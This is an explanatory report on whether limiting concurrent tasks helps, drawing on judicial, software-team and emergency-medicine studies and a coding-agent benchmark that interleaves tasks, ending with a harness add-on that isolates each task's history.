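In the online shop example, an agent has three jobs that need two hours each. It switches five times if it rotates among them every hour, but only twice if it finishes each job before starting the next. At 0.2 seconds per switch, the second approach saves 0.6 seconds in six hours of work. A person who changed tasks every minute for six hours would lose only about 72 seconds. Alternating can delay results even when switching takes no time, but the switching delay measured in the laboratory is far too small to justify limiting concurrent goals on projects of this length.

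Switching takes longer if the agent has to rebuild its understanding of a project each time it returns. Parnin and Rugaber cite observations at software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. At that rate, the three extra switches would add 45 minutes, or an eighth of the total working time. Language models may lose time in a similar way whenever they have to reread files to reconstruct what they were doing.

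Even then, waiting can delay the work more than switching does. When the migration has to wait four hours for the user's approval, doing the other two jobs in the meantime shortens the average delivery time for the three jobs by more than three hours. If the agent then takes 15 minutes to recover its place in the migration, that adds only 5 minutes to the average.

Lost goals could matter more than either kind of delay. If suspending a two-hour job creates a 1% chance that the agent never returns to it, the expected loss is 72 seconds of work, equal to the delay from 360 switches at 0.2 seconds each. That does not include the harm to a user who believes the job is done. An agent that confuses the test database with the live one may also do damage that takes days to repair. The case for a goal limit therefore depends on how often agents forget suspended goals, confuse them or have to reconstruct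 them, which can't be determined from laboratory response times.

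## Judges who keep many cases open

In the online shop example, rotating among the three jobs delayed the average result even when switching took no time. Economists have studied this kind of delay in Italian labour courts, where judges have hundreds of cases pending and may go months between hearings of the same case. In one court, six judges changed the order in which they took up cases while their colleagues carried on as before.

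### Three tasks of four units

Suppose tasks A, B and C each need four units of work. A worker who finishes each task before starting the next delivers them after 4, 8 and 12 units, an average of 8. A worker who rotates, doing one unit of each task at a time, delivers them after 10, 11 and 12 units, an average of 11. Both workers do the same total work and finish C at the same time, but rotating delays A by six units and B by three.

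If the work stops after nine units, the first worker has delivered two tasks, while the second has completed three quarters of every task and delivered none. This matters for agents because a spending cap can end a run at any point.

The extra work of switching tasks widens the gap, because the first worker switches twice and the second eleven times. The last two columns of the table add half a unit of work for each switch.

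| Delivery time | In turn | In rotation | In turn, with switch cost | In rotation, with switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 10 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Task B | 8 | 11 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Task C | 12 | 12 | 13 | 17.5 |
| Average | 8 | 11 | 8.5 | 16 |

### When rotation does no harm

The first worker's advantage depends on the tasks being of similar length. Suppose one task needs ten units and the other two need one unit each. The best order is shortest first, which delivers the tasks after 1, 2 and 12 units, an average of 5. A worker who finishes the long task first delivers after 10, 11 and 12 units, an average of 11. Rotation is a good compromise for someone who can't tell in advance which tasks are short. Across all possible orders, it averages about 5.3 units, compared with 8 for finishing the tasks one at a time in random order.

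Rotation can also be worthwhile when unfinished work has value. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2010), in *Task Juggling*, give the example of a judge who can issue a preliminary injunction early in a trial. But if projects are valuable only when they start and when they finish, it is better to start them all and then complete them one at a time than to keep rotating. With three four-unit tasks, the worker would do the first unit of each and then finish them after 6, 9 and 12 units. All three tasks would have a first result after three units, and the average completion time of 9 is only slightly worse than the best possible average of 8.

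### A growing pile of open projects

Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2014), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, extend the argument to a worker who receives projects faster than anyone could finish them. The worker divides a fixed amount of effort equally among all the projects already started. If c is the largest number of projects the worker could finish in a month, ν the number they start and ω the number they actually finish, the 2010 version of the theory gives

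(ν − ω) / c = ln(ν / ω)

whenever ν is greater than c. For example, a worker who could finish 10 projects a month but starts 12 will finish only about 8.2. After a year, about 45 projects are open, and a new one takes about five and a half months from its start. If the worker starts 15 a month, output falls to about 6.3. The model includes no switch cost or forgetting. The missing output is in the half-finished projects, which absorb effort that could have completed older ones.

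This loss lasts only as long as the pile of open projects keeps growing. Once the pile is stable, a worker who starts 10 projects a month also finishes 10, and a larger pile only makes each project take longer (an example of Little's law). A goal limit should therefore raise output most for an agent that constantly receives new requests and would otherwise start each one immediately. An agent with a fixed list of three jobs can finish them all in any order, though the order affects when results arrive.

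Coviello and colleagues also suggest that people start too many projects because clients press them to. Each client benefits when the worker starts their project, but this delays the other clients' projects. In their model, the worker starts too many projects however much effort it takes clients to apply this pressure. Italian law pushed judges in the same direction by requiring an early first hearing for every case.

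### Labour judges in Milan

Records from Milan's labour court fit this theory. Coviello and colleagues report that judges there opened about 130 cases per quarter and closed slightly fewer. The average judge's active caseload grew from about 100 in 2000 to more than 200 in 2005. Cases took longer over the same period, even when counted from the first hearing, although the judges were gaining experience and worked no less hard. But this trend could have other causes, and a judge who falls behind for some other reason will also accumulate open cases.

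Ichino, Persico and Coviello (2015), in *The inefficiency of worker time use*, try to isolate the effect of juggling cases. They compare each judge with the same judge at other times (judge fixed effects), which removes lasting differences in ability. They also use the lottery that assigns cases, which prevents judges from choosing easy ones. *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010), an earlier version of the study, combined the lottery with a rule that judges must hold the first hearing within 60 days of filing, so they could not leave new cases unopened until they had dealt with the old ones.

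The estimated effect is large. Cases take about 2% longer when a judge juggles 1% more, according to the summary by Bray, Coviello and colleagues in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (2016). They explain that the estimate uses differences in case difficulty to predict how much a judge juggles. That makes it hard to completely separate the effect of concurrency from the effect of workload. A judge who draws difficult cases has more of them open but also has more work to do, and the extra work would delay other cases even if the judge finished each one in turn.

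### Which case to take up next

The Milan study left open whether judges could change their schedules in practice, and sceptics in the judiciary said they could not. Bray and colleagues first worked out when judges should change them. This depends on whether the *hazard rate*, the chance that the next hearing will close a case, rises or falls as the judge holds more hearings on that case.

Suppose half of all cases are easy, with an 80% chance of closing at each hearing, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The judge can't tell which is which. A new case has a 50% chance of closing at its first hearing. If it stays open, it is probably hard, and its chance of closing at the next hearing falls to 32%. The judge should then hear a new case instead of returning to the old one. But if each case requires a roughly fixed amount of work, the judge should return to the old case, because each hearing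 leaves less to do and makes the next one more likely to close it.

Bray and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. The solution scores each case by its Gittins index, the highest average chance of completion per hearing that the judge can get by staying with the case for some number of hearings, with later hearings counting for less. If the hazard rate (the chance that an open case will be completed at its next hearing) falls with each hearing, the case with the fewest hearings has the highest score, so the judge should rotate among cases. If the hazard rate rises, the case with the most hearings does, so the judge should finish it before starting another.

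At the Labour Court of Appeals in Rome, the chance that a hearing would close a case that was still open rose from 29% at the first hearing to 37% at the second, 45% at the third and 50% at the fourth. Judges were also less likely to close a case they had not heard for a long time, as one would expect if they forget the facts. This effect was statistically significant for six of the eight types of case, but its estimated size is hard to believe. For health and safety cases, each extra day of waiting reduced the chance of closing the case by 0.76 percentage points. At that rate, holding a hearing two months sooner would more than double its chance of closing the case.

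The same reasoning applies to an agent's goals. A database migration with a known list of tables gets closer to completion with each table, so it makes sense to finish it. A bug that remains after several attempted repairs may be hard to fix. The agent might do better to set it aside and write the documentation, but a strict limit of one open goal would forbid that.

### Six judges in Rome

Cases in the Rome court needed an average of 2.3 hearings of about 20 minutes each. Judges scheduled one hearing at a time, and each new hearing went to the end of the calendar. They usually returned to a case about nine months later, after hearing more than 500 others.

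On 1 January 2011, six judges in one of the court's five divisions changed this system. When a new case arrived, they estimated how many hearings it would need, usually two to four, and booked all of them at once. Lawyers needed at least six weeks to prepare between hearings, so a judge who finished one case before opening another would have been idle most of the time. The judges therefore still kept many cases open, and the experiment tested a move towards finishing cases in turn, not a limit of one open case per judge.

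Bray and colleagues compared the six judges with 44 others in the same court, using records of about 185,000 hearings from July 2005 to December 2014. The whole court became slower over this period, so they compared the change in each group and attributed the difference to the new schedule. The table gives the results before adjustment for the judge, the month or the type of case. The wait is the time since the previous hearing or, for a first hearing, since filing.

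| Measure | Six judges: before → after | Other judges: before → after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings that closed a case | 38.4% → 39.5% | 38.7% → 30.8% | +9.0 points |
| Average wait for a hearing | 333 → 356 days | 264 → 336 days | −48 days |
| Rulings appealed | 11.4% → 1.4% | 7.8% → 1.5% | −3.8 points |

(The paper's text gives 31.8% instead of 30.8% for the other judges' closing rate, but this is a slip in subtraction.)

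The six judges' average wait grew by 23 days, but the other judges' grew by 71. At 2.3 hearings per case, the 48-day difference adds up to 111 days, or 12% of the duration Bray and colleagues would have expected without the change. They calculated durations this way because half of all cases took longer than 1.78 years, and many were still unfinished when the records ended. Adjusting for differences between judges and between months barely changes the effect on waits (47 days) but reduces the effect on the closing rate to 4.9 percentage points.

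### Selection, workload and the size of the trial

The court assigned cases to judges at random, but the six judges on the new schedule chose to adopt it. The president of the division had heard about the Milan results at a workshop, contacted the researchers and persuaded five colleagues to take part. These six may have been unusually willing to improve, which could explain the results. Bray and colleagues argue against this explanation because the six held hearings somewhat less often after the change, relative to the other judges, so they do not seem to have worked harder.

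However, the same fact raises a problem with the comparison. According to the paper's totals, recorded hearings in the six judges' division fell slightly, from about 3,100 a year to 3,000. In the rest of the court they rose from about 13,300 a year to 20,800, while the number of judges fell from 44 to 36. Random assignment makes each judge's cases similar in kind, but the number of cases can still grow faster for some judges. If the other judges were under more pressure, their waits would have grown longer anyway. The adjusted estimates account for the types of case and the parties, but not for this difference in workload.

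Six judges are also a small group. To test whether the results were due to chance, Bray and colleagues picked groups of judges at random 10,000 times and compared each group with the rest of the court. With the adjustments for judge and month, only 368 of these groups did better than the real one on both waits and closing rates. This is reassuring, but the test is easier to pass than one on waits alone, because a random group had to beat the real one on both measures. The six judges also belonged to the same division, so anything else that changed there in 2011 would have affected all of them, and groups picked at random from across the court don't account for that.

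The comparison also assumes that waits in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the new schedule. Before 2011, waits were growing about 4 days a year faster for the six judges, with a margin of error of about 12 days. The trends may therefore have been equal, or they may have differed enough to produce much of the 48-day effect over several years.

### Appeals as a measure of quality

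About a year into the trial, the six judges reported forgetting fewer facts and suggested that their rulings had become fairer. Bray and colleagues then checked how often the parties appealed to Italy's supreme court. The paper's headline figure is a 3.8 percentage point reduction in the probability of an appeal (written as "3.8%"). With all the adjustments, the reduction is 1.5 points.

Even this smaller figure is doubtful. The data on appeals cover only cases that ended before February 2012, 13 months after the change, and many of those cases must have begun under the old schedule. Recorded appeals also fell by about four fifths among the judges who changed nothing, perhaps because many appeals had not yet reached the records. With the same proportional fall, the six judges' rate would have dropped from 11.4% to about 2.2% without any improvement in their rulings. Their actual rate was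 1.4%, so less than one percentage point of the drop can be attributed to the new schedule.

An appeal is also only an indirect sign of a bad ruling. People who lose a case may accept an unfair decision because an appeal costs too much, or challenge a fair one because a lot of money is at stake. The share of rulings that the supreme court overturned would better measure whether the judges made fewer mistakes.

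## Software teams with work-in-progress limits

Some software teams directly limit the number of items they have open, whereas the six judges in Rome changed the order of their hearings but still kept many cases open. In kanban, a team shows its work on a board whose columns stand for stages such as design, coding and testing. When the number of items in progress reaches the limit, nobody may start another until the team finishes one.

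Advocates of work-in-progress limits often cite Little's law, a theorem about queues. The law is useful, but it doesn't show that a lower limit makes a team more productive.

### Little's law

The law relates three averages:

work in progress = throughput × lead time

A team that has 12 items in progress and finishes 3 a day has an average lead time of 4 days. Lead time must be measured from when work on an item starts if only started items count as work in progress, or from when the item is requested if queued items count too.

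People mostly use the law to calculate a quantity that is hard to measure from two that are easy to measure. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 in her inbox. Dividing 150 by 50 gives her average response time, three days, without the need to time any replies.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because an item in the queue is also accumulating waiting time. In the online shop example, the agent rotates among three two-hour jobs every hour, and each job takes four hours from start to finish. That makes 12 job-hours over the six-hour run, or an average of two jobs under way. The law gives the same average, since the agent finishes half a job per hour and 0.5 × 4 = 2.

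Little and Graves show that Little's Law is exact over any period that begins and ends with nothing in the system, as long as every item that enters also leaves. The order in which items are completed doesn't matter. Most teams never run out of work, so for them the law is an approximation. It requires a fairly long period in which the amount of work in progress ends about where it began and the average age of open items stays the same.

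They illustrate the condition about age with a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week. Under the law, a doll would stay in the shop for 50 weeks. But one in ten of the replacement dolls has a mauve hat, which customers dislike, and the shop sells only about one of those every two years. After five years, about half the stock has mauve hats. The other dolls sell in less than 50 weeks, while the ones with mauve hats keep getting older. An agent that abandons goals would distort the figures in the same way, because the average lead time of its finished goals would look good while the abandoned ones aged.

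### What the law leaves open

Halving the work in progress halves the lead time if throughput stays the same, and the common error is to assume that it will. In AWS's *Deliver Faster by Limiting Work in Progress*, doubling the work in progress to 20 items doubles the delivery time to 10 weeks. That is correct if the team completes two items a week in both cases, but a team considering a limit needs to know whether the limit would change its throughput.

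Others claim that the theory itself favours low limits. PHZ's *Understanding the WIP Limit and Impediments in Scrum* (2012) says Little's law means that each programmer should have only one task at a time. PMI, a professional body for project managers, advises teams to reduce their limits to raise throughput and credits the principle to queueing theory. Neither conclusion follows from the law. Project Production Institute's *Unintended Consequences of Using Work-In-Process to Increase Throughput* warns against the opposite mistake of adding more and more work in progress in the hope that output will rise to match. Little himself describes the law as a tool for measurement, not forecasting.

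In the online shop example, a limit can reduce work in progress without shortening the lead time. Suppose again that the agent begins with the migration, works on it for an hour, and then has to wait four hours for the user's approval.

| Measure | Limit of one | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of goals under way | 1 | 1.67 |
| Goals finished per hour | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time from start to finish | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
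| Average time from request to finish | 8 hours | 4.7 hours |

The limit reduces both work in progress and throughput by 40%, so by Little's law the average time from start to finish doesn't change.

### How a low limit starves a worker

A worker sits idle when every open task is waiting for something and the limit prevents it from starting another. Suppose a coding agent thinks for 2 minutes and then waits 3 minutes for a build, which turns source code into a program it can test. With one open task, the agent is busy for 2 minutes out of every 5, or 40% of the time. A second task can use 2 of the 3 idle minutes, raising this to 80%. Three tasks would need 6 minutes of thinking in every 5, so the agent would always be busy and tasks would begin to wait for it.

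If each task takes ten of these rounds, the results are as follows.

| Open tasks | Time busy | Tasks finished per hour | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.2 | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 80% | 2.4 | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 100% | 3 | 80 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | 3 | 120 minutes |

*Performance Modelling*, from the University of Edinburgh, gives the formula that links the columns. The share of time a worker is busy equals throughput multiplied by the working time per task. With two open tasks, that is 2.4 tasks per hour × ⅓ hour per task = 80%. Moving from one open task to two doubles output without lengthening lead time. Each task beyond the third adds delay without increasing output.

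The table assumes that builds always take 3 minutes and can run side by side. When times vary, all the open tasks may happen to be waiting at once, so it takes more of them to keep the agent busy. A textbook by Hopp and Spearman uses a benchmark for this situation, the *practical worst case*, which applies to a production line with a fixed cap on the number of jobs:

throughput = w / (W₀ + w − 1) × r

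Here w is the cap, r is the rate of the slowest station, and W₀ is r multiplied by the time a job would take if it never queued. This is also the smallest number of jobs that could keep a perfectly regular line fully busy. The formula assumes that the stations are equally fast and that their processing times vary so much that the time already spent on a job doesn't help predict how much remains.

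Gallego, in *Throughput, Work-in-Process, and Cycle Time*, gives an informal derivation. If w jobs are spread evenly over N stations, a job arriving at a station finds, on average, (w − 1)/N other jobs there. It has to wait for those jobs before its own processing, so its total time on the line is 1 + (w − 1)/N times the minimum. Little's law then gives the throughput.

Gallego's example has four stations that each take two hours. A job therefore takes at least eight hours, r is 0.5 jobs per hour, and W₀ is 4.

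| Cap | Jobs per hour, regular times | Jobs per hour, practical worst case | Lead time, practical worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 14 hours |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 22 hours |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 38 hours |

A cap of four is ideal for the regular line, but when times vary this much it yields only 57% of the maximum output. Raising the cap from four to eight increases output by 27% and lead time by 57%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much lateness matters, which the formula doesn't include. The shape of the curve is more relevant to agents than the exact numbers, because an agent is not a line of four equal stations.

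The same model also supports caps. On a line with five one-hour stations, a cap of four jobs yields half a job per hour. Releasing jobs at random times at that average rate gives the same output but leaves an average of five jobs on the line, because new jobs keep arriving when it is already congested. However, the capped line produces this much only if another job is always ready to start, so jobs also wait outside the line.

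### Evidence from kanban teams

Software Innovation, a Scandinavian company that makes document management software, switched from Scrum to kanban in 2010. Under Scrum, its teams had worked in three-week periods and chosen all the work items for each period at the start. Under kanban, they took items from the backlog one at a time, with a limit on how many could be in progress at once. In *Quantifying the Effect of Using Kanban versus Scrum*, Sjøberg, Johnsen and Solberg (2012) compared the two methods using more than 12,000 items from 2009 to 2011.

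| Measure | Scrum | Kanban |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for bugs | 12 days | 5 days |
| Lead time for other items | 14 days | 7 days |
| Bugs fixed per person each quarter | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Other items finished per person each quarter | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| New bugs each quarter, weighted by severity | 1,774 | 1,591 |

Lead time roughly halved, but most of the improvement came before teams switched from Scrum to kanban. Lead time here runs from when an item is next in line on the board until it is ready for release, so it excludes time in the backlog. In 2010, teams still using Scrum took 4.7 days for a bug and 8.2 days for other items, compared with 5.4 and 7.4 days under kanban. Two employees attributed the earlier improvement to a relaxation of the Scrum rules at the end of 2009. The fall in new bugs is also weak evidence for kanban, because the high numbers under Scrum came from the first half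 of 2009.

Productivity fell by 21% for bugs and rose by 73% for other items. Items may have changed in size, so Sjøberg and colleagues also counted the lines of code each person changed, which fell by 11% for bugs and rose by 21% for the rest. The company had meanwhile hired more people, ended its estimation meetings and given up cross-functional teams. Any of these changes could have affected output, so the results don't isolate the limit's effect. Johnsen and Solberg were also managers at the company and had considered Scrum too rigid.

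By Little's law, work in progress equals the number of items finished per day multiplied by their lead time in days. This gives a rough estimate of 107 items under Scrum and 78 under kanban, a fall of 27%. Over the same period, the number of items finished per quarter rose by about 50%. By this estimate, higher output from a larger staff shortened lead times more than lower work in progress did. The true fall in work in progress may have been larger, though, because the published lead times leave out the slowest tenth of items.

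The study also has some evidence about abandoned work. Four of the company's staff recalled that the team never finished some of the items it started under Scrum. Under kanban, they said, developers could stay with one item until it was done, and they finished everything they started. But all four, including Johnsen and Solberg, preferred kanban.

A later study, *An empirical study of WIP in kanban teams* (Sjøberg, 2018), looked at work in progress itself instead of a change of method. It analysed more than 8,000 items that five teams at a software company had developed over four years. Less work in progress went with shorter lead times, as advocates of kanban predict, but also with lower productivity, which they do not predict. These findings are compatible. For example, if work in progress doubles and throughput rises by half, lead time rises by a third. Sjøberg concluded that it was difficult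 to name an optimal limit because it depends on which result a company cares about. There was not enough data to measure quality, and Sjøberg warned of several problems with the productivity measure.

These correlations don't establish that work in progress caused either result. When customers send more requests, a team may start more items and also work harder. A team that splits its work into smaller items will have more of them open and will finish more of them, even if it produces the same software. A long lead time can also cause high work in progress, because a developer may open a second item when the first is stuck. Finally, limiting a team's open items is different from limiting each person's. Five developers with five open items may have one each, and a team limit of three might leave two of them with nothing to do.

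*Does Limit on Work-In-Progress (WIP) in Software Development Matter?* (Skeie, 2014), a master's thesis from the University of Oslo, found a similar pattern in a software company's records from 2008 to 2013. Averaged across teams, work in progress had a correlation of 0.4 with throughput and 0.2 with both lead time and bugs. These are weak relationships, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The strongest correlation in the thesis links more work in progress with more output. Skeie nevertheless concludes that limits matter, and The Agile Echo, a site about agile methods, quotes this conclusion as evidence that limits work.

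*Multitasking Across Industry Projects* (2020) examined 14,655 weeks of work by individual developers at a company, who contributed to more than one project in 22% of those weeks. It found that developers who concentrated on fewer projects were more productive, but that the average number of projects they worked on per day had no effect. The study measured productivity by the number of changes to files, which is at best a rough guide to how much useful work someone did.

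### Why vendors' figures are weak evidence

Companies that sell project management tools publish much more impressive results. GitScrum's *Why Do WIP Limits Matter for Development Teams?* credits the company's limits with a 35% increase in completion rates but describes no study. It also repeats the common misreading of Gloria Mark's 23-minute average as time lost per switch. Such figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because teams often adopt a new method when things are going badly, and some would have recovered anyway. Vendors also have little reason to publish cases where a limit made no difference.

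Broadcom's *The Impact of Agile. Quantified* is more informative because it reports a drawback. It draws on data from 13,000 active teams using the company's Rally software. Teams with less than one open item per person took half as long per item as teams with seven or more, and had a quarter as many defects. But very low work in progress also went with 34% lower productivity, which Broadcom attributes to people having nothing else to do when work gets blocked. A vendor that recommends limits has no obvious motive to invent this finding. Broadcom also warns that the correlations may not be causal, although the section's heading, "Cut Time to Market in Half", implies that they are.

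The figures do not fit Little's law well. If one team has seven times as much work in progress as another and takes only twice as long per item, it should finish 3.5 times as many items, a much larger gap than Broadcom reports. This may be partly because Broadcom converts productivity to percentile scores and uses the median time for completed items. Items that a team started and then forgot would add to its work in progress but not appear in that median, so the comparison could hide the abandonment that a limit is supposed to prevent.

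### Emergency physicians and the intermediate optimum

In the formulas above, more open work may stop raising output but never lowers it. Many people expect output to fall eventually. In InfoQ's *How Kanban Works*, the agile coach Amr Noaman Abdel-Hamid draws a curve in which throughput rises with work in progress, peaks and then declines because of stress and task switching. The curve isn't based on data, but a study of physicians found a similar one.

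*Does Multitasking Improve Performance?* (Kc, 2014) uses records from a busy hospital emergency department. Physicians there take on new patients while earlier ones wait, much as an agent can take on another task while a build runs. One measure was the *busy period*, the time a physician takes to discharge a group of patients. If a physician accepts a patient at 10 a.m., adds two more and discharges the last of the three at 2 p.m., the busy period is four hours. According to 1Cademy's *Busy Period*, a student summary, the data covered 19,562 busy periods, averaging 4.97 hours and 7.46 patients.

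Physicians discharged patients faster as they handled more at once, but only up to a point, after which they slowed down. 1Cademy's *Hypothesis 2 Results* reports that output peaked at about five patients per physician, although the best number probably differs between physicians. Quality followed a similar pattern. Return visits within 24 hours were least common when a physician handled about four patients at once, and physicians detected fewer diagnoses when they handled more.

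Kc argues that a second or third patient fills time the physician would otherwise spend idle. Once little idle time remains, another patient mainly adds interruptions, coordination and the effort of resuming each case. Goizueta Business School's *The effect of multitasking on worker performance* adds that a low level of stress may help people think, which could explain why quality improved at first. The results are evidence against a limit of one, which was too low for both speed and quality. They also suggest that a limit chosen for output alone may be slightly too high for quality.

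Physicians seem to limit how many patients they handle at once. *Emergency physicians' active patient queues* covered 64 physicians and 9,822 shifts, and found that they added patients for the first several hours, held the number steady mid-shift and reduced it towards the end. The number rose only slightly when the department was busier. This pattern complicates comparisons between low and high multitasking, because physicians with few patients are often at the start or end of a shift, when they may also be fresher or more tired.

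Some of the cost comes from the order of patients rather than their number. *The Cost of Task Switching* (2024) analysed three years of records from two emergency departments in Vancouver. It counted a switch whenever a physician's next patient had a different type of complaint. It covers only the start of each shift, before the first laboratory results came back, when physicians mostly saw new patients and earlier ones rarely interrupted them. Physicians can choose whom to see next, so the study used the variety of complaints in the waiting room to predict how often they would switch.

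A 10% increase in switching reduced the number of patients seen per hour by 8.65% at one department and 11.53% at the other, with no significant effect on return visits or readmissions. These estimates can only apply to small changes, since extrapolating them to a 100% increase would imply that physicians see almost no patients. The measure of variety also tends to be lower when the queue is long, so the result depends on separating the effect of switching from any tendency of physicians to work faster when the waiting room is full. If the effect is real, it is a switch cost like those found in laboratory experiments, and limiting the number of open patients would not remove it. Grouping similar patients would help more. In a simulation, dividing patients into two queues by type of complaint cut the average wait by nearly 40%.

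In some kinds of work, output has no clear peak as the number of concurrent projects rises. *Information, Technology, and Information Worker Productivity*, which used data on more than 1,300 projects at a recruiting firm, found that people who worked on more projects at once completed more of them, though each additional project added less to their output.

The position of the peak depends on how long tasks wait and how much each open task interferes with the others. The table shows how many tasks the coding agent would finish per hour if each additional open task added 10% to its thinking time, perhaps because it had to reread more text.

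| Open tasks | No wait | 3-minute builds | 10-minute builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.0** | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | **2.1** |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best limit is one task when nothing has to wait, three with 3-minute builds, and five with 10-minute builds, so a harness with a single fixed limit would suit some kinds of work and not others. The 10% interference figure is only an assumption. Measuring how much open tasks interfere with each other would take experiments on agents, such as one that compares caps of one and two.

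## Coding agents that return to unfinished tasks

Switch-SWE, a November 2026 benchmark by Chang and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of how unfinished tasks interfere with one another. It interleaves each coding task with four others, and agents completed fewer tasks when they had to switch. In tests on two models, nearly all of this loss disappeared when the harness hid the history of the other tasks, even though the agent still had five tasks open.

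### The same task with and without interruptions

The 200 scored tasks come from 19 Python projects. Each consists of several cumulative requests, which Chang and colleagues reconstructed mainly from bug reports and code reviews. In one task, the agent must first add a compact way to save an object, then add the ability to restore it from three formats, and finally ensure that a failed restoration leaves the existing object unchanged. The agent fails the task if it loses track of the second request while working on the third.

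In the uninterrupted session, the agent receives these requests in order, then an instruction to finish and submit. In the switched session, it receives the same messages in the same order, with requests from four other tasks in between. If A is the scored task, the sequence might be A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit A. The median switched session has 22 requests, 15 changes of task and 3 returns to the scored task.

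Each task has its own copy of the project's files, which stays as the agent left it. Every request names the copy to work in, so the agent doesn't have to remember to return to a task or guess which one is current. But it gets no summary of its earlier work there. The files contain its code, but the earlier requests and the reasons for its choices are in a conversation that all five tasks share.

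The result depends only on the scored task, where the agent's final changes must pass hidden tests of the new behaviour without breaking existing behaviour. A run that ends without a usable submission counts as a failure.

### Fewer completed tasks and more tokens

Chang and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness. In the table, the loss is the difference in percentage points between the two sessions. For half of the tasks, the other work was nearby, meaning it changed different files in the same folders, and for the rest it was in distant folders.

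| Model and harness | Completed, uninterrupted | Completed, switched | Loss | Loss, nearby work | Loss, distant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
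| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 45.7% | 34.2% | 11.5 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

On average, the agents completed about a quarter fewer tasks when they had to switch between them. Switching also moved GLM-5.3 into first place, ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had led without interruptions. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were one point apart in the uninterrupted sessions but 8.5 points apart in the switched ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6.5 points and still finished last, so a small loss does not imply good performance.

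Each system attempted each task once per session type. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a single system's loss is about 5 points if the two runs are independent, and probably a little less because both runs use the same tasks. GLM-5.3's 6-point loss would therefore be weak evidence by itself, and so is its narrow lead over Claude Opus 5. The fact that all seven systems lost points is more convincing, although they all worked on the same tasks.

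All seven systems lost more when the other work was distant from the scored task than when it was nearby. This is surprising because, if similar memories compete, work in the same folder should be easier to confuse with the scored task and should do more harm. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may teach the agent something it can reuse. The distant group does not seem to have been harder to begin with, because five of the seven systems did better on it without interruptions. But the two groups contain different tasks, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

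Switching also made the scored task itself more expensive. Claude Opus 5 used an average of 3.1 million tokens for a whole uninterrupted session. In switched sessions, it used 5.3 million on the returns to the scored task alone, not counting the first request, the submission or any of the other tasks. The model made only slightly more calls, but each call had to process a longer conversation. Across the seven systems, these returns used 1.4 to 2.9 times the tokens of a complete uninterrupted session. (For whole switched sessions, the paper's text gives a range of 4.5 to 11.1 times, but the averages in its table work out at 3.1 to 11.9.)

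### Two failed runs

One failure involved Click, a library for building command-line programs. The task concerned flags, such as `--verbose`, whose default is set to True. True should stay True for a yes-or-no flag, but if the flag stands for some other value, True should mean "use that value". A later request extended this rule to defaults that a function computes.

Without interruptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied one rule to both computed and ordinary defaults and passed every test. In the switched session, it handled computed defaults correctly, but the older code for ordinary defaults still wrongly converted True for yes-or-no flags. The agent's own checks passed, but in the hidden tests the code passed all 732 tests of existing behaviour and only three of the seven for the new behaviour.

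Chang and colleagues classify this as lost state, because the agent added the second requirement without checking that the first still held. However, they report that even before the first interruption, the agent treated the first requirement as already in place. The mistake may therefore have begun as a failure to check, which the agent did not correct when it returned.

In the other run, GPT-5.6 Sol confused one task with the rest. It was repairing Moto, a tool that simulates Amazon's cloud services for testing. After working on four other tasks, it returned to the right files and made the intended repair. When told to submit, it inspected the changes in all five copies of the project instead of just one, and never produced a patch that the test system could apply. In the uninterrupted session, the same model passed all 13 tests.

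Other runs went well. In a task for the graph library NetworkX, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeatedly returned to unfinished work, built on structures it had created earlier and passed all 66 tests. Chang and colleagues say both kinds of failure recur, but individual runs can't show how much of the average loss each kind accounts for.

### Hiding the other tasks

The remedy is the add-on for the OpenCode harness that keeps several goals open but shows the model only the relevant part of the conversation. It works in four steps:

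1. An extra model call assigns each new request to an existing or new task, based on the purpose of the request and any file paths or names from the code.
2. The add-on selects the relevant earlier exchanges, keeping each request together with the agent's actions and their results. General instructions and exchanges that it could not assign remain visible.
3. Another model call updates the record of the task's state, including relevant files and open questions. The record distinguishes between what the user required, what a tool reported and what the agent merely claimed, so that an unverified "done" does not become a fact.
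4. When the agent returns to a task, the model receives the record and the selected exchanges. The user's original requests and the latest exchanges stay word for word. The record replaces older exchanges only where it covers their content.

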